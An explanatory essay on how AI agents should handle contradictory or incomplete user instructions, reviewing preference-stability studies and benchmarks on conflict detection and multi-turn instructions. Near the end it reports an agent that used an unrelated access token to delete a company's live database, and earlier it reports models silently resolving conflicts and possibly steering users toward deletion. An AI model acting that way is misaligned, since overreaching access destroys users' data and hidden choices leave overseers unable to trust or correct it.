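The agent would record the answer as provisional, along with the question and the alternatives it offered. "Keep the recordings" may have meant only that the person would rather lose the installers. When the alternatives change, the agent should ask again. It also needs to remember what the person has already turned down. Someone who can't rank Finance files against recent work might agree to lose 110 GB of recent work instead of 105 GB of Finance files, and later to lose 110 GB of Finance files instead of the recent work. Each swap seems acceptable, but after both the person loses 5 GB more of Finance files than under the original plan.

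Finally, the agent would avoid steering the person, which is hard to do. Showing people their contradictions, as the second view recommends, can pressure them into changing their answers. After the roulette experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students who had reversed their preferences, and pressed them harder the longer they resisted. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after the interviewer showed that she could keep taking their points by selling them the riskier bet at their own high price, swapping it for the safer bet they preferred, and buying that back for less. Two refused to change anything.

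The player in the published interview lost 149 points in one such round. He conceded he might change something, but said cutting his price for the riskier bet to 399 points would be "just to make myself look rational". So a person who resolves a contradiction under pressure may only be giving the agent the consistency it asked for. An agent that finds a contradiction should be willing to leave it unresolved if the work can continue without a decision.

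### Facts that nobody makes up

This view covers fewer questions than it might seem to, because many of the limits on a task are facts about the person's situation. The other team either uses its folder or doesn't, and the law may require the company to keep certain Finance records for years. People can be wrong about these facts, but their answers don't create them. An agent that treated the Finance rule as a half-formed preference, and invited the person to explore it, could talk them out of meeting a legal duty.

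Even where preferences matter, many are settled enough for ordinary work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can be adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh price against quality. The gambling experiments also used bets of nearly equal average value, so the form of the question could easily change the answer. Slovic reports that researchers eventually eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone who clears out the drive every month has had some of that practice. The view applies best to a person facing a trade-off for the first time, such as which of their own three instructions to relax.

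The other main objection is that an agent that helps people form their aims gains influence over them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that a system trying to satisfy people's current preferences may shift those preferences in undesirable ways, and they say it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. On the shared drive, an agent scored on reaching 200 GB would do better if its users cared less about old files, so training could favour questions that make deletion sound harmless.

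Doctors face a similar problem when they ask a patient to choose a treatment. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whose work Slovic discusses, argues that a doctor who presents the options helps construct the patient's preference, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. He offers no simple guidelines for this. A doctor influences one patient at a time, but a widely used agent that always lists "delete" first could push many people in the same direction, and none of them could tell from their own conversation. Its developer could check for this by randomly varying the order and wording of the options and measuring how much the answers change.

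## Are inconsistent answers random errors?

Suppose the person responsible for the shared drive says on Monday that the agent may delete the meeting recordings, and on Thursday that it may not. On the first view, one of the answers is probably a mistake, and the agent should weigh them. On the second, both may be sincere, because the person has two conflicting wishes. On the sixth, the person may have had no settled opinion on either day. The agent should respond differently in each case, so it matters which explanation is usually right.

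### The same kidney patients, up to ten times

The most direct evidence comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), in which the same people answered the same moral questions repeatedly over two weeks. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Study One had 30 participants, and its patients differed in the decades of life they would gain, their children, their drinking and their criminal records. Study Two had 82 participants, and its patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, working hours and weight.

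Each participant could take part in up to ten sessions, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two. To make the repeats harder to recognise, the software switched which side each patient was on and changed the order of their features. Three of the six pairs were easy, with nearly everyone choosing the same patient, and the other three were meant to divide people.

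Many participants dropped out, so the results come from the 19 and 52 people who answered at least 300 questions. Boerstler and colleagues scored stability as the share of times a person chose the patient they favoured more often, so an even split would score 50 per cent.

| Repeated pairs | Stability in Study One | Stability in Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98.9% to 99.5% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
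| Meant to divide people | 89.7% to 95.3% | 85.8% to 87.9% |

In Study One, only the pair with 89.7 per cent stability really divided the participants. On the four pairs that did so across the two studies, people departed from their usual choice about 10 to 14 per cent of the time. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18 per cent, which is wider than its tables support.)

Two answers from the same person disagree more often than either one departs from the person's usual choice. Based on the average and spread of the scores for the least stable pair, two of a person's answers picked at random would differ about one time in five. Only 5 of the 52 people in Study Two gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

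After each choice in Study Two, a confirmation prompt showed which patient was about to get the kidney, and the participant could continue or go back. For every repeated pair, participants went back in under 2 per cent of trials. Even if every withdrawal had prevented an unusual choice, the prompt would have caught at most about one in eight unusual choices on the least stable pair. A prompt that can catch a wrong click will still miss an answer that the person means at the time.

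### Slips, close calls and clashes

A noise model with one fixed error rate doesn't fit these results, because people departed from their usual choice at most about 1 per cent of the time on easy pairs but 14 per cent on the hardest. The Boltzmann model, in which errors become more common as the options get closer in value, fits much better. It can reproduce both rates if the options in a typical easy pair differ in value by nearly three times as much as those in the hardest pair.

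The easy pairs also suggest that careless slips were rare. They were about 99 per cent stable in Study One, even though it had no confirmation prompt. This is encouraging for an agent that has to trust a "yes" about something irreplaceable, because slips don't become rarer as the stakes rise. However, Boerstler and colleagues discarded every session in which someone failed an attention check, so a distracted office worker may slip more often.

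To test whether answers were less stable when two patients were close in priority, the researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used those weights to calculate a priority score for each patient. On the hard pairs in Study Two, stability rose with the difference between the two scores (correlation 0.43). The researchers estimated the weights from the same answers whose stability they were trying to explain, which may have strengthened the correlation.

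Haste doesn't seem to cause inconsistent answers. On one hard pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they didn't, and the other two hard pairs showed the same pattern. *Time will tell* (2018) shows how response times can help recover preferences from noisy choices. An agent could treat a long hesitation before "yes, delete it" as a reason to check, although an interruption such as a phone call may also explain the delay.

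The second view can explain these results too. In one easy pair, the favoured patient would gain 20 years of life instead of 5, had more dependants and had waited longer. Only working hours clearly favoured the other patient. In one hard pair, one patient had waited longer and was a normal weight, while the other would gain more years and had two dependants. All five features differed in both pairs, so the number of differences can't explain why the hard pair was harder. Someone who believes that kidneys should go to those who have waited longest, and also to those who will benefit most, has two principles that conflict in the hard pair.

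The study can't separate the effect of clashing principles from that of an ordinary close call, because its hard pairs involved both. It would have needed close pairs without any clash, such as two patients who differed only by a few months of waiting.

### A different rule on a different day

A person might also use a different rule in each session. To check for this, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each participant's answers from each session. They had the models choose a patient from every possible pair, 5.76 million pairs in Study Two, and counted how often two models agreed. For comparison, they trained models on answers from an artificial participant that applied one fixed set of rules without error. The table gives the average agreement for one of the two kinds of model they used.

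| Models compared | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Artificial participant with a fixed rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |

People agreed with themselves only about six percentage points more than they agreed with one another. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between the real participants and the artificial participant as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session. If they are right, a Boltzmann model with fixed values is wrong, because the values change between sessions.

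The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the artificial participant never made a mistake. Even a real person with fixed values would make occasional errors, so each session's model would learn from some wrong answers. That alone would lower the agreement between models. A better comparison would use artificial participants that make errors at the rate found on the repeated pairs. Without it, the result suggests but doesn't establish that people change their rules.

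Other research finds similar levels of inconsistency but does not agree on the cause. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) cites evidence that people who repeat a choice between risky options choose the same way 75 to 85 per cent of the time on average. It names two common sources of inconsistency: people may want different things in different circumstances, or they may want the same thing throughout but report it wrongly.

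Practice seems to reduce mistakes. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports that most participants made at most one "mistaken" choice by the fifth time they chose from the same menus, even though they received no feedback. If errors occurred at a constant rate, the fifth round would be no better than the first. Participants may have been working out what they wanted, or they may have known all along and been getting used to the task.

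Errors may also come in clusters, like the lapses of attention described earlier. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state systematically distort their answers, and proposes a way to audit for this.

Deciding who should get a kidney is very different from deciding what to delete from a shared drive. The participants were judging strangers in an imaginary situation, with nothing at stake for themselves, and every hard question weighed one person's claim against another's. "Don't delete the payroll records" is usually a plain limit that the person doesn't want to trade away. People may give instructions like that as consistently as they answered the easy pairs, while the choice between losing old Finance files and losing recent work is probably more like the hard ones.

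### Repeated questions about AI systems

Recent studies come somewhat closer to the questions an agent would ask, but none retests a person's answers about prohibitions over several days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about the person. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time.

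If we ignore ties and assume that every judgment had the same independent chance of being wrong, this agreement implies an error rate of 20 per cent. Agreement was 74 per cent when the person had first called one answer "much better" and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". The Boltzmann model predicts more agreement when preferences are stronger, but with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance.

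In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry first said whether an assistant should do certain things automatically, ask first, or never do them. They then supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet. One group approved or refused every action, and a second decided only on the actions that a model passed on to them. In these two groups, what happened matched the participants' earlier preferences for the same actions about 75 per cent of the time.

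The third group wrote standing rules in advance, and 114 of their 140 rules required the assistant to ask first. When the assistant asked about actions beyond its task, they approved 133 of 199. These approvals don't contradict the rules, since someone who says "ask me before deleting anything" may well say "yes" when asked. An agent that treated an approval as a change of mind and dropped the rule would be making a serious mistake.

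The differences between the groups are harder to attribute to random error. The same seven unrequested actions went ahead 40 per cent of the time in the group that decided on everything and 60 per cent of the time in the group that wrote rules. Random slips should have affected both groups about equally, so how permission was arranged probably changed the answers, as the sixth view predicts. However, Yan extended recruitment for only the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

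Some apparent contradictions disappear when the agent looks at the context. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey in which 203 people in the United States set permissions for an imaginary assistant. The same person would often share a type of data, such as their location, with one app or for one purpose but not another. Similarly, someone who lets an agent delete old recordings from a training course but not from client meetings has one rule with a condition they may never have stated. An agent that averages the two answers will misjudge both cases.

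### Sorting the inconsistencies by cause

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that these explanations need different treatment. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains language models on people's judgments of the models' replies.) They looked at 44 cases in which one person gave the same chatbot exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 25 to the person having no real opinion, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, 4 to faults in the rating task, such as careless reading, and 1 to a genuine but unsettled attitude.

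One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These examples are persuasive, but the percentages are less so, because Ghafouri and colleagues inferred the cause largely from the subject of the exchange and had no separate evidence of what the raters were thinking. For example, they took a changed score for a greeting to mean that the rater had no opinion.

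A defender of the first view could add these causes to a noise model by letting error rates vary across people and questions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is possible, but object that a single model with more parameters would still not clearly distinguish answers that carry no information from answers that are informative only under a particular wording. They add that the errors don't cancel out. In a collection of ratings of harmful requests, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half.

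This last argument compares different people, which weakens it. The less consistent raters may have been more tolerant. Also, someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Showing bias would require evidence that the same person's answers shift in one direction when they become less reliable.

The evidence for the sixth view has also weakened. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) gathered 323 experiments that compared what people chose with how they valued the options, including experiments on preference reversals like those of Lichtenstein and Slovic. Once the analysis accounted for an estimate of people's average preference, the share who chose the safer option looked largely consistent with stable preferences plus noise. A reversal is therefore weaker evidence of a made-up preference than it first appears. But the share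 of people choosing an option can stay steady while individuals change their minds, so an agent with one user can't rely much on this result to conclude that the user's preferences are stable.

Even a patterned inconsistency can be hard to classify. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled what each segment did in the story, then repeated the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places both times but often gave the segments different labels, mostly because the same sequence of labels started one step earlier or later. Independent errors would be unlikely to produce that pattern, but the study tested only one expert, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

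### When the agent has the wrong noise model

Research on learning from behaviour gives mixed evidence on how much harm an agent does by treating a change of mind as a random error. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases, such as caring too much about immediate results, and had a program infer what they wanted. The program's inferences were very poor when it assumed random (Boltzmann) errors instead of the actual bias. It often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it had the details wrong. This suggests that an agent should identify the kind of inconsistency it faces before estimating the exact rate.

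Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of a person's behaviour is good enough for inferring their goals. They studied demonstrations, in which a program watches a person act and infers the reward they are pursuing. They first showed that when actions can vary continuously, a model can be arbitrarily close to the person's real behaviour and still lead the program to infer a badly wrong reward. The proof uses a hypothetical person who behaves oddly in exactly the actions that the program happens to observe.

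Their second result assumes that behaviour responds smoothly to what the person wants. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them choose vanilla. Under a precise version of this condition, with a constant c that measures how strongly it holds:

expected squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average difference between the person's behaviour and the model

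Improving the model of the person then lowers the maximum error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues tested this in grid mazes and a lunar-landing game with simulated people, some short-sighted and others overconfident in their control. They also used landings by ten real people. In each case, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward.

These results don't cover yes/no answers about prohibitions. An agent that underestimates how often people wrongly say "yes" to such questions can delete a folder it should have left alone, as in the earlier example of the forgetful person. An agent should therefore not apply the low slip rate from the easy kidney pairs to permissions.

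Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, studied how instability affects the choice of questions. They simulated people who scored each option by adding up its weighted features, and asked each one 5 to 50 questions. Some programs chose each question based on earlier answers, much as the third view recommends, and another chose at random. Each setup had 50 simulated people and 3 to 15 features.

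The benefit of choosing questions carefully depended heavily on the source of the inconsistency. When the simulated person's weights stayed fixed and noise affected only the final comparison, so that close calls were the least reliable, the better of the two question-choosing methods beat random questions even when the noise was strong. When the person drew slightly different weights for every question, choosing the questions carefully gave almost no advantage. Both kinds of person would look inconsistent to an agent, but carefully chosen questions would be worthwhile only with the first.

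Keswani and colleagues also had some people change their weights once, partway through. With five features, the better method usually recovered within 20 further questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, both methods often did no better than asking random questions, and sometimes did worse, because they kept choosing questions that suited the old preferences. An agent that expects such changes can give older answers less weight, but for prohibitions this has the same danger as the "latest statement wins" rule.

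The methods also performed poorly when their model of the person's rule had the wrong form. Some simulated people used if-then rules, but the programs treated every feature as simply adding to a score. In these cases, when there were few features, carefully chosen questions were no better than random ones, and sometimes worse. Many office prohibitions have an if-then form, such as "keep it if a client has signed it".

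### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation leaves a different pattern when someone asks the same question repeatedly.

| Explanation | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| Random error | The answer changes as often within a session as between sessions, and usually returns to the same choice |
| Clash of wishes | The answer changes when two of the person's own rules disagree, and much less when the options are merely close |
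| Change of mind | The answer switches once and then stays switched |
| No settled view | The answer depends on the wording, the order of the options or what came just before |

An agent can't ask its user the same question 20 times, but when two answers conflict, it can check whether they were about the same folder, purpose and circumstances. If they were, it can show the user both answers with their dates and ask whether one was a mistake, something has changed, both still matter, or the user can't decide. People may also be wrong about why they answered as they did, so the agent should keep the files until it has a clear reply.

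To settle the question, researchers would need an experiment with real instructions. Participants could direct an agent that tidies a copy of their own files, which they would then keep using. The agent would ask about four kinds of case: clear prohibitions, close choices between near-identical drafts where no wishes clash, trade-offs between two things the person wants to keep, and facts the researchers can check, such as who opened a folder last week. It would ask each question twice in a session and again in several sessions over two weeks, changing the wording or the order of the options in a random half of the repeats.

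People may answer inconsistently because two options are almost equally good or because each is better in a different way. The kidney study could not separate these causes, but comparing answers about near-identical drafts with answers about drafts that involve trade-offs would. Comparing repeated questions within a session with repeats between sessions would separate random errors from changes of mind. Boerstler and colleagues' data may already contain part of the answer, because they showed each repeated pair twice per session in Study Two, but they report only a combined stability rate.

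The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose that answers differ 10 per cent of the time within a session and 20 per cent of the time between sessions. About 200 repeated questions of each kind would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level, if the repeats were independent. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, so the researchers should spread the questions over many participants and plan for more than 200 of each kind.

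## Do current agents notice contradictions and gaps?

An agent has to notice that two answers conflict before it can ask its user which to follow. The second view assumes that it will notice, and the third assumes that it can tell when something is missing. In the business-planning dialogues of Mirabi and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash did not flag most of the faulty answers. An agent that says nothing may have missed the fault, or may be able to find it but carry on anyway. These failures need different remedies, so it helps to test for them separately.

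### Finding a conflict when asked

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested both. It began with 100 writing requests, such as an email asking a software developer for a product demonstration. GPT-4o added requirements about content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style, then wrote further requirements that conflicted with them. For example, one request asks for exactly five sentences and later for at least ten. Human annotators corrected the results and revised doubtful cases, such as "150–200 words" paired with "brief". This produced 864 requests with one conflict each.

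In the first test, the models had to say whether a request contained conflicting requirements. Some requests did and some didn't. The score, called F1, penalises both kinds of mistake:

F1 = 2 × conflicts found / (2 × conflicts found + conflicts missed + false alarms)

He and colleagues don't list the false alarms for this test, but the number can be calculated from their scores, because the same 100 conflict-free requests count towards a model's score on every type of conflict. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 88.5 per cent on five of the nine types. A model gets that score if it finds all 100 conflicts of a type and raises 26 false alarms, since 200/226 is 88.5 per cent. The last two columns of the table come from similar calculations. The third column covers clashes between a rule about a word and a required phrase, such as a ban on "unforgettable" in a text that must begin "Embark on an unforgettable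 journey".

| Model | Average F1 | Word–phrase conflicts found, out of 100 | False alarms on 100 conflict-free requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.5% | 94 | 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.3% | 100 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 84.9% | 68 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.1% | 25 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.1% | 99 | 72 |

The two Claude Sonnet models have almost the same average score but make opposite mistakes. The newer one found every word–phrase conflict but also objected to about a quarter of the sound requests. The older one raised few false alarms but missed more than half of these conflicts. The newer model's mistakes are preferable for an agent that deletes files, because a false alarm only takes up someone's time. Some of its alarms may also have been correct, since a request with so many requirements could contain a conflict that the annotators overlooked.

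### Mentioning it unprompted

In the second test, the models received conflicting requests as ordinary tasks, without being told to look for problems. GPT-4o then classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels in 98 per cent of a sample of 400.

When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o went ahead without mentioning them 97.5 per cent of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned conflicts the most often of the six models, but still in only 45 per cent of its replies. It asked the user what to do in 36 per cent, and made its own choice and said so in 9 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned conflicts in 32 per cent of replies when there were one or two, and in 64 per cent when there were five or six.

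The models seem able to detect most of the conflicts they don't mention. When asked directly, GPT-4o found about 85 per cent of the single conflicts, but when given the same kind of request as a task, it mentioned the conflict about 2 per cent of the time. The models tended to satisfy whichever requirement came later, so they applied something like the "latest statement wins" rule without the user knowing.

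One possible remedy is to tell the model to check for conflicts before it starts and to ask about any it finds. He et al. tested this on requests with one conflict and on requests with none.

| Model | Mentioned the conflict unprompted | Asked about it when told to check | Asked needlessly when told to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 82% | 28% |
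| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4% | 84% | 22% |

The instruction worked, but the needless questions are a serious problem when conflicts are rare. If one request in twenty contained a conflict, GPT-4o would interrupt the user on 43 per cent of requests, and only about one question in nine would concern a real conflict.

Models seem to do better when checking is a separate task. In the first test, GPT-4o raised 13 false alarms per 100 instead of 40 when its only job was to explain and judge the request. At that rate it would interrupt the user on about 17 per cent of requests, and a quarter of its questions would concern a real conflict. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the separate check may not explain the whole improvement, but all four models raised fewer false alarms with it. An agent could therefore have a second copy of the model check the instructions before it begins.

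Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025, was the newest model in these tests, and later models may point out problems more often. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, the newest Claude and GPT models never proceeded when a tool reported two matching records. But the tool's output stated the problem explicitly, and the conflicts in *ConInstruct* are also visible in the text of the request. The three instructions from the person responsible for the shared drive conflict only because of how much the folders hold, so an agent would have to measure the folders to discover the conflict.

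### Knowing whose instruction counts

An agent in an office may take instructions from a company policy, a manager, a colleague and a tool. If somebody has already ranked these sources, the agent can settle many conflicts without asking, as long as it applies the ranking correctly.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 853 tasks. Each competing instruction had a number, and models were told that the lower number wins. About half the tasks were short programming problems with 12 style rules, such as whether to indent by two spaces or four. These problems averaged almost ten conflicts each, and six of the rules still applied after the conflicts were resolved. The other tasks came from the instructions of 46 real agents, with up to seven levels of authority. To pass, a model had to satisfy every instruction that still applied, and its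 programs also had to work.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 42.7 per cent, followed by GPT-5.4 at 39.4 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.2 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 25.3 per cent. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at least 80 per cent is attainable. By contrast, OpenAI reports scores above 99 per cent for GPT-5 on tests with only two levels of authority.

The models score lower under all-or-nothing marking than they would on a single conflict. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 passed 60.9 per cent of the programming tasks. If its failures were independent and all came from the six rules, it followed each rule about 92 per cent of the time. That rate is acceptable for a rule about indentation but too low for a prohibition on deleting things.

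The conflicts themselves caused much of the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of applicable rules fixed and compared tasks that had no conflicts with tasks that had up to 11. Sonnet 4.6's score was 24.1 percentage points lower with conflicts. Performance also depended on details that should make no difference. When they changed the authority numbers slightly without changing their order, GPT-5.4's result switched between pass and fail on 16.4 per cent of tasks, although some of these switches may be ordinary variation between runs.

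Because the prompt explained how to resolve every conflict, these results are weak evidence of whether a model would have reported one. They do show that an agent can't be relied on to follow a ranking it is given. For a few important prohibitions, it would be safer to have an ordinary program apply the ranking and pass the agent only the rule that wins.

### Unclear messages during a task

The tests above put every instruction in one prompt, but people also contradict themselves or leave things out in the middle of a job. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added such faults to simulated customer-service and delivery tasks and tested 24 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model rewrote the customers' messages, using a prompt tuned to disrupt OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while keeping every task solvable.

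With faulty messages, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 81 to 72 per cent on one set of tasks and from 53 to 45 per cent on another. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate, with reasoning on, fell from 73 to 65 per cent on the first set and from 51 to 41 per cent on the second. Faulty tool replies did more harm on the first set, reducing GPT-5.2's success rate to 61 per cent.

Wang and colleagues' detailed results don't fully support their claims that contradiction is the most destructive fault in users' messages and that ambiguity has a limited effect. The table shows GPT-5.2's success rates.

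| Setting | Clear messages | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 79.2% | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Retail | 73.2% | 55.2% | 59.1% |
| In-store services | 65.0% | 47.9% | 45.0% |
| Delivery | 51.0% | 53.0% | 48.0% |

Ambiguity lowered GPT-5.2's score more than contradiction did in two of the four settings, and in retail it lowered every model's score more. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because another table in the paper lists GPT-5.2's score on delivery tasks with clear messages as 62.1 per cent instead of 51.0.

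Some of the faults in the examples were mild. In one example, a customer asks how many suitcases their booking allows. In the "inconsistent" version, they add that they think it is either one or three but aren't sure. That is uncertainty rather than contradiction, and the agent can resolve it by looking up the booking. But an agent on the shared drive has no record to consult when its user wants two incompatible things. The benchmark checks whether the agent completes the task, and a stricter measure also checks whether each step was sound. The benchmark doesn't report how often agents noticed a contradiction or told the user about it.

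Faults introduced in the middle of a task usually did more damage than faults at the beginning or end, which bears on when an agent should check. Wang and colleagues suggest that by then a model has become more decided and treats the faulty information as reliable.

### Guessing before the instructions are complete

A similar problem arises when people give instructions a piece at a time. Someone might tell an agent to free some space on the drive, say in the next message that they need 200 GB, and only then add that it must not delete anything from Finance. After the first message, the agent doesn't know how much space to free or which files it must keep, and it can either ask or guess.

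In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Philippe Laban and his colleagues tested models on 600 complete instructions that they had split into small pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation, so a model could get a missing detail by asking for it. In one example, the user first asks only "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and later adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses two every 15 minutes.

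Fifteen models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took part in over 200,000 conversations. On average, they scored 39 per cent lower than when they received the original instruction all at once. In the task closest to an agent's work, writing commands for a piece of software, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 94.7 to 62.9 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 97.8 to 36.3 per cent. If anything, the rules favoured guessing, because a conversation ended in success as soon as one attempt was correct.

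When instructions were scattered, the models lost more consistency than ability. A model's score on its better runs of the same instruction fell by 16 per cent on average, while the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. So a user who has once seen an agent handle scattered instructions well can't count on it doing so again.

Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed a full solution too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that solution even after new information contradicted it. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, which is worrying because users may well state prohibitions in the middle. The early solutions in these experiments were only text, which the model could replace, but an agent that acts on its first guess may delete the Finance files before the user mentions the rule.

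Later models have improved a little. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found a drop of 33 per cent, compared with 39 per cent originally. On Python programming, some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent. Provenance Brief (2026), which summarises the article under the same title, names GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 among the models. The improvement may be smaller than six points because The Decoder describes a comparison with the same pieces in a single message, whereas the original test used the original wording as its baseline. Using the single-message baseline, the older drop would have been about 36 per cent.

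### Possible causes

Models may guess instead of asking because of how they are trained. Developers often reward a model for completing a request, and if a grader gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a question, a guess that is right one time in ten scores better on average than asking. Some benchmarks have the same bias. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a model that asked a question instead of answering would fail, which is fair because the prompt contains everything it needs. None of the four experiments varied how a model was trained, so they can't confirm this explanation. The closest evidence is the clarifier of Deng and colleagues, which learned from its rewards when a question was worth asking. It shows that rewards can change when a model asks, but not that ordinary rewards discourage models from asking.

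Wang and colleagues instead suggest that reasoning models build elaborate justifications for faults because developers clean the training data so thoroughly that the models never learn to ignore them. They didn't test this by training a model on messier data. Their scores are also little evidence that reasoning makes a model more fragile, because Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score fell about as much with reasoning off as with it on.

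Laban and colleagues tested some explanations for why models become unreliable when an instruction comes in pieces. Chance variation in the models' output wasn't the main problem. At the setting with the least randomness, the gap between GPT-4o's better and worse runs shrank from 17.8 to 2.8 points when it had the full instruction, but stayed at around 30 points when the instruction came in pieces. The number of pieces wasn't the main problem either, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became unreliable with only two. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

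A model might also lose track of earlier messages, in which case repeating them should solve the problem. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces, in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece at a time, with earlier pieces repeated in every message | 61.8 | 65.3 |
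| One piece at a time, with everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repetition helped, so losing track of earlier messages probably explains part of the drop. But in both the second and last rows, the final message the model receives contains all the pieces, and GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower when a conversation full of its own early attempts came first. This is the best evidence that premature commitment is itself harmful.

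An agent can avoid much of that harm if, before it deletes anything, it gathers all the user's instructions into one message, leaves out its own earlier guesses, and gives the message to a new copy of the model to plan from. The agent can also send the message to the separate check for conflicts and show it to the user, who can see whether anything is missing.

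## What happens when agents guess at unstated limits?

Under the fourth view, an agent may fill a gap with a sensible assumption and carry on, while under the fifth it must treat silence as a refusal. The choice between them depends on how often agents guess wrongly about unstated limits and how much useful work a more cautious agent would leave undone. The loss of PocketOS's database in April 2026 is a good first case because people disagree about whether the agent broke a rule or filled a gap.

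### What PocketOS had and hadn't ruled out

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, is the main first-hand account. The agent, Cursor, was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the company's system, when it found that some login details didn't match. It looked for an access token (a key that lets a program use an online service) and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete data stored with Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't require confirmation.

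Afterwards, the agent quoted some of the rules it had been working under. The table compares these rules with limits that Crane's post doesn't mention anyone stating.

| Limit | Had anyone told the agent? | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Don't guess | Yes | Assumed, by its own account, that the deletion would affect only staging |
| Don't run irreversible git commands unless the user asks | Yes | Sent an irreversible command to the cloud provider, which git had no part in |
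| Don't touch the live system | Crane says only that the task was in staging | Deleted the live database |
| Use the token only for web addresses | Crane mentions no such rule | Used it to delete a volume |

Crane presents the deletion as a breach of explicit safety rules. Ji and colleagues attribute it to a gap in the instruction, which didn't enforce the user's intent that the agent stay in staging. Each is partly right. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) describes the second rule as a safeguard against destructive commands in general, but the rule named only git. Strictly speaking, then, the agent broke only the rule against guessing. That rule is hard to follow, because an agent that has made a false assumption may not treat it as a guess.

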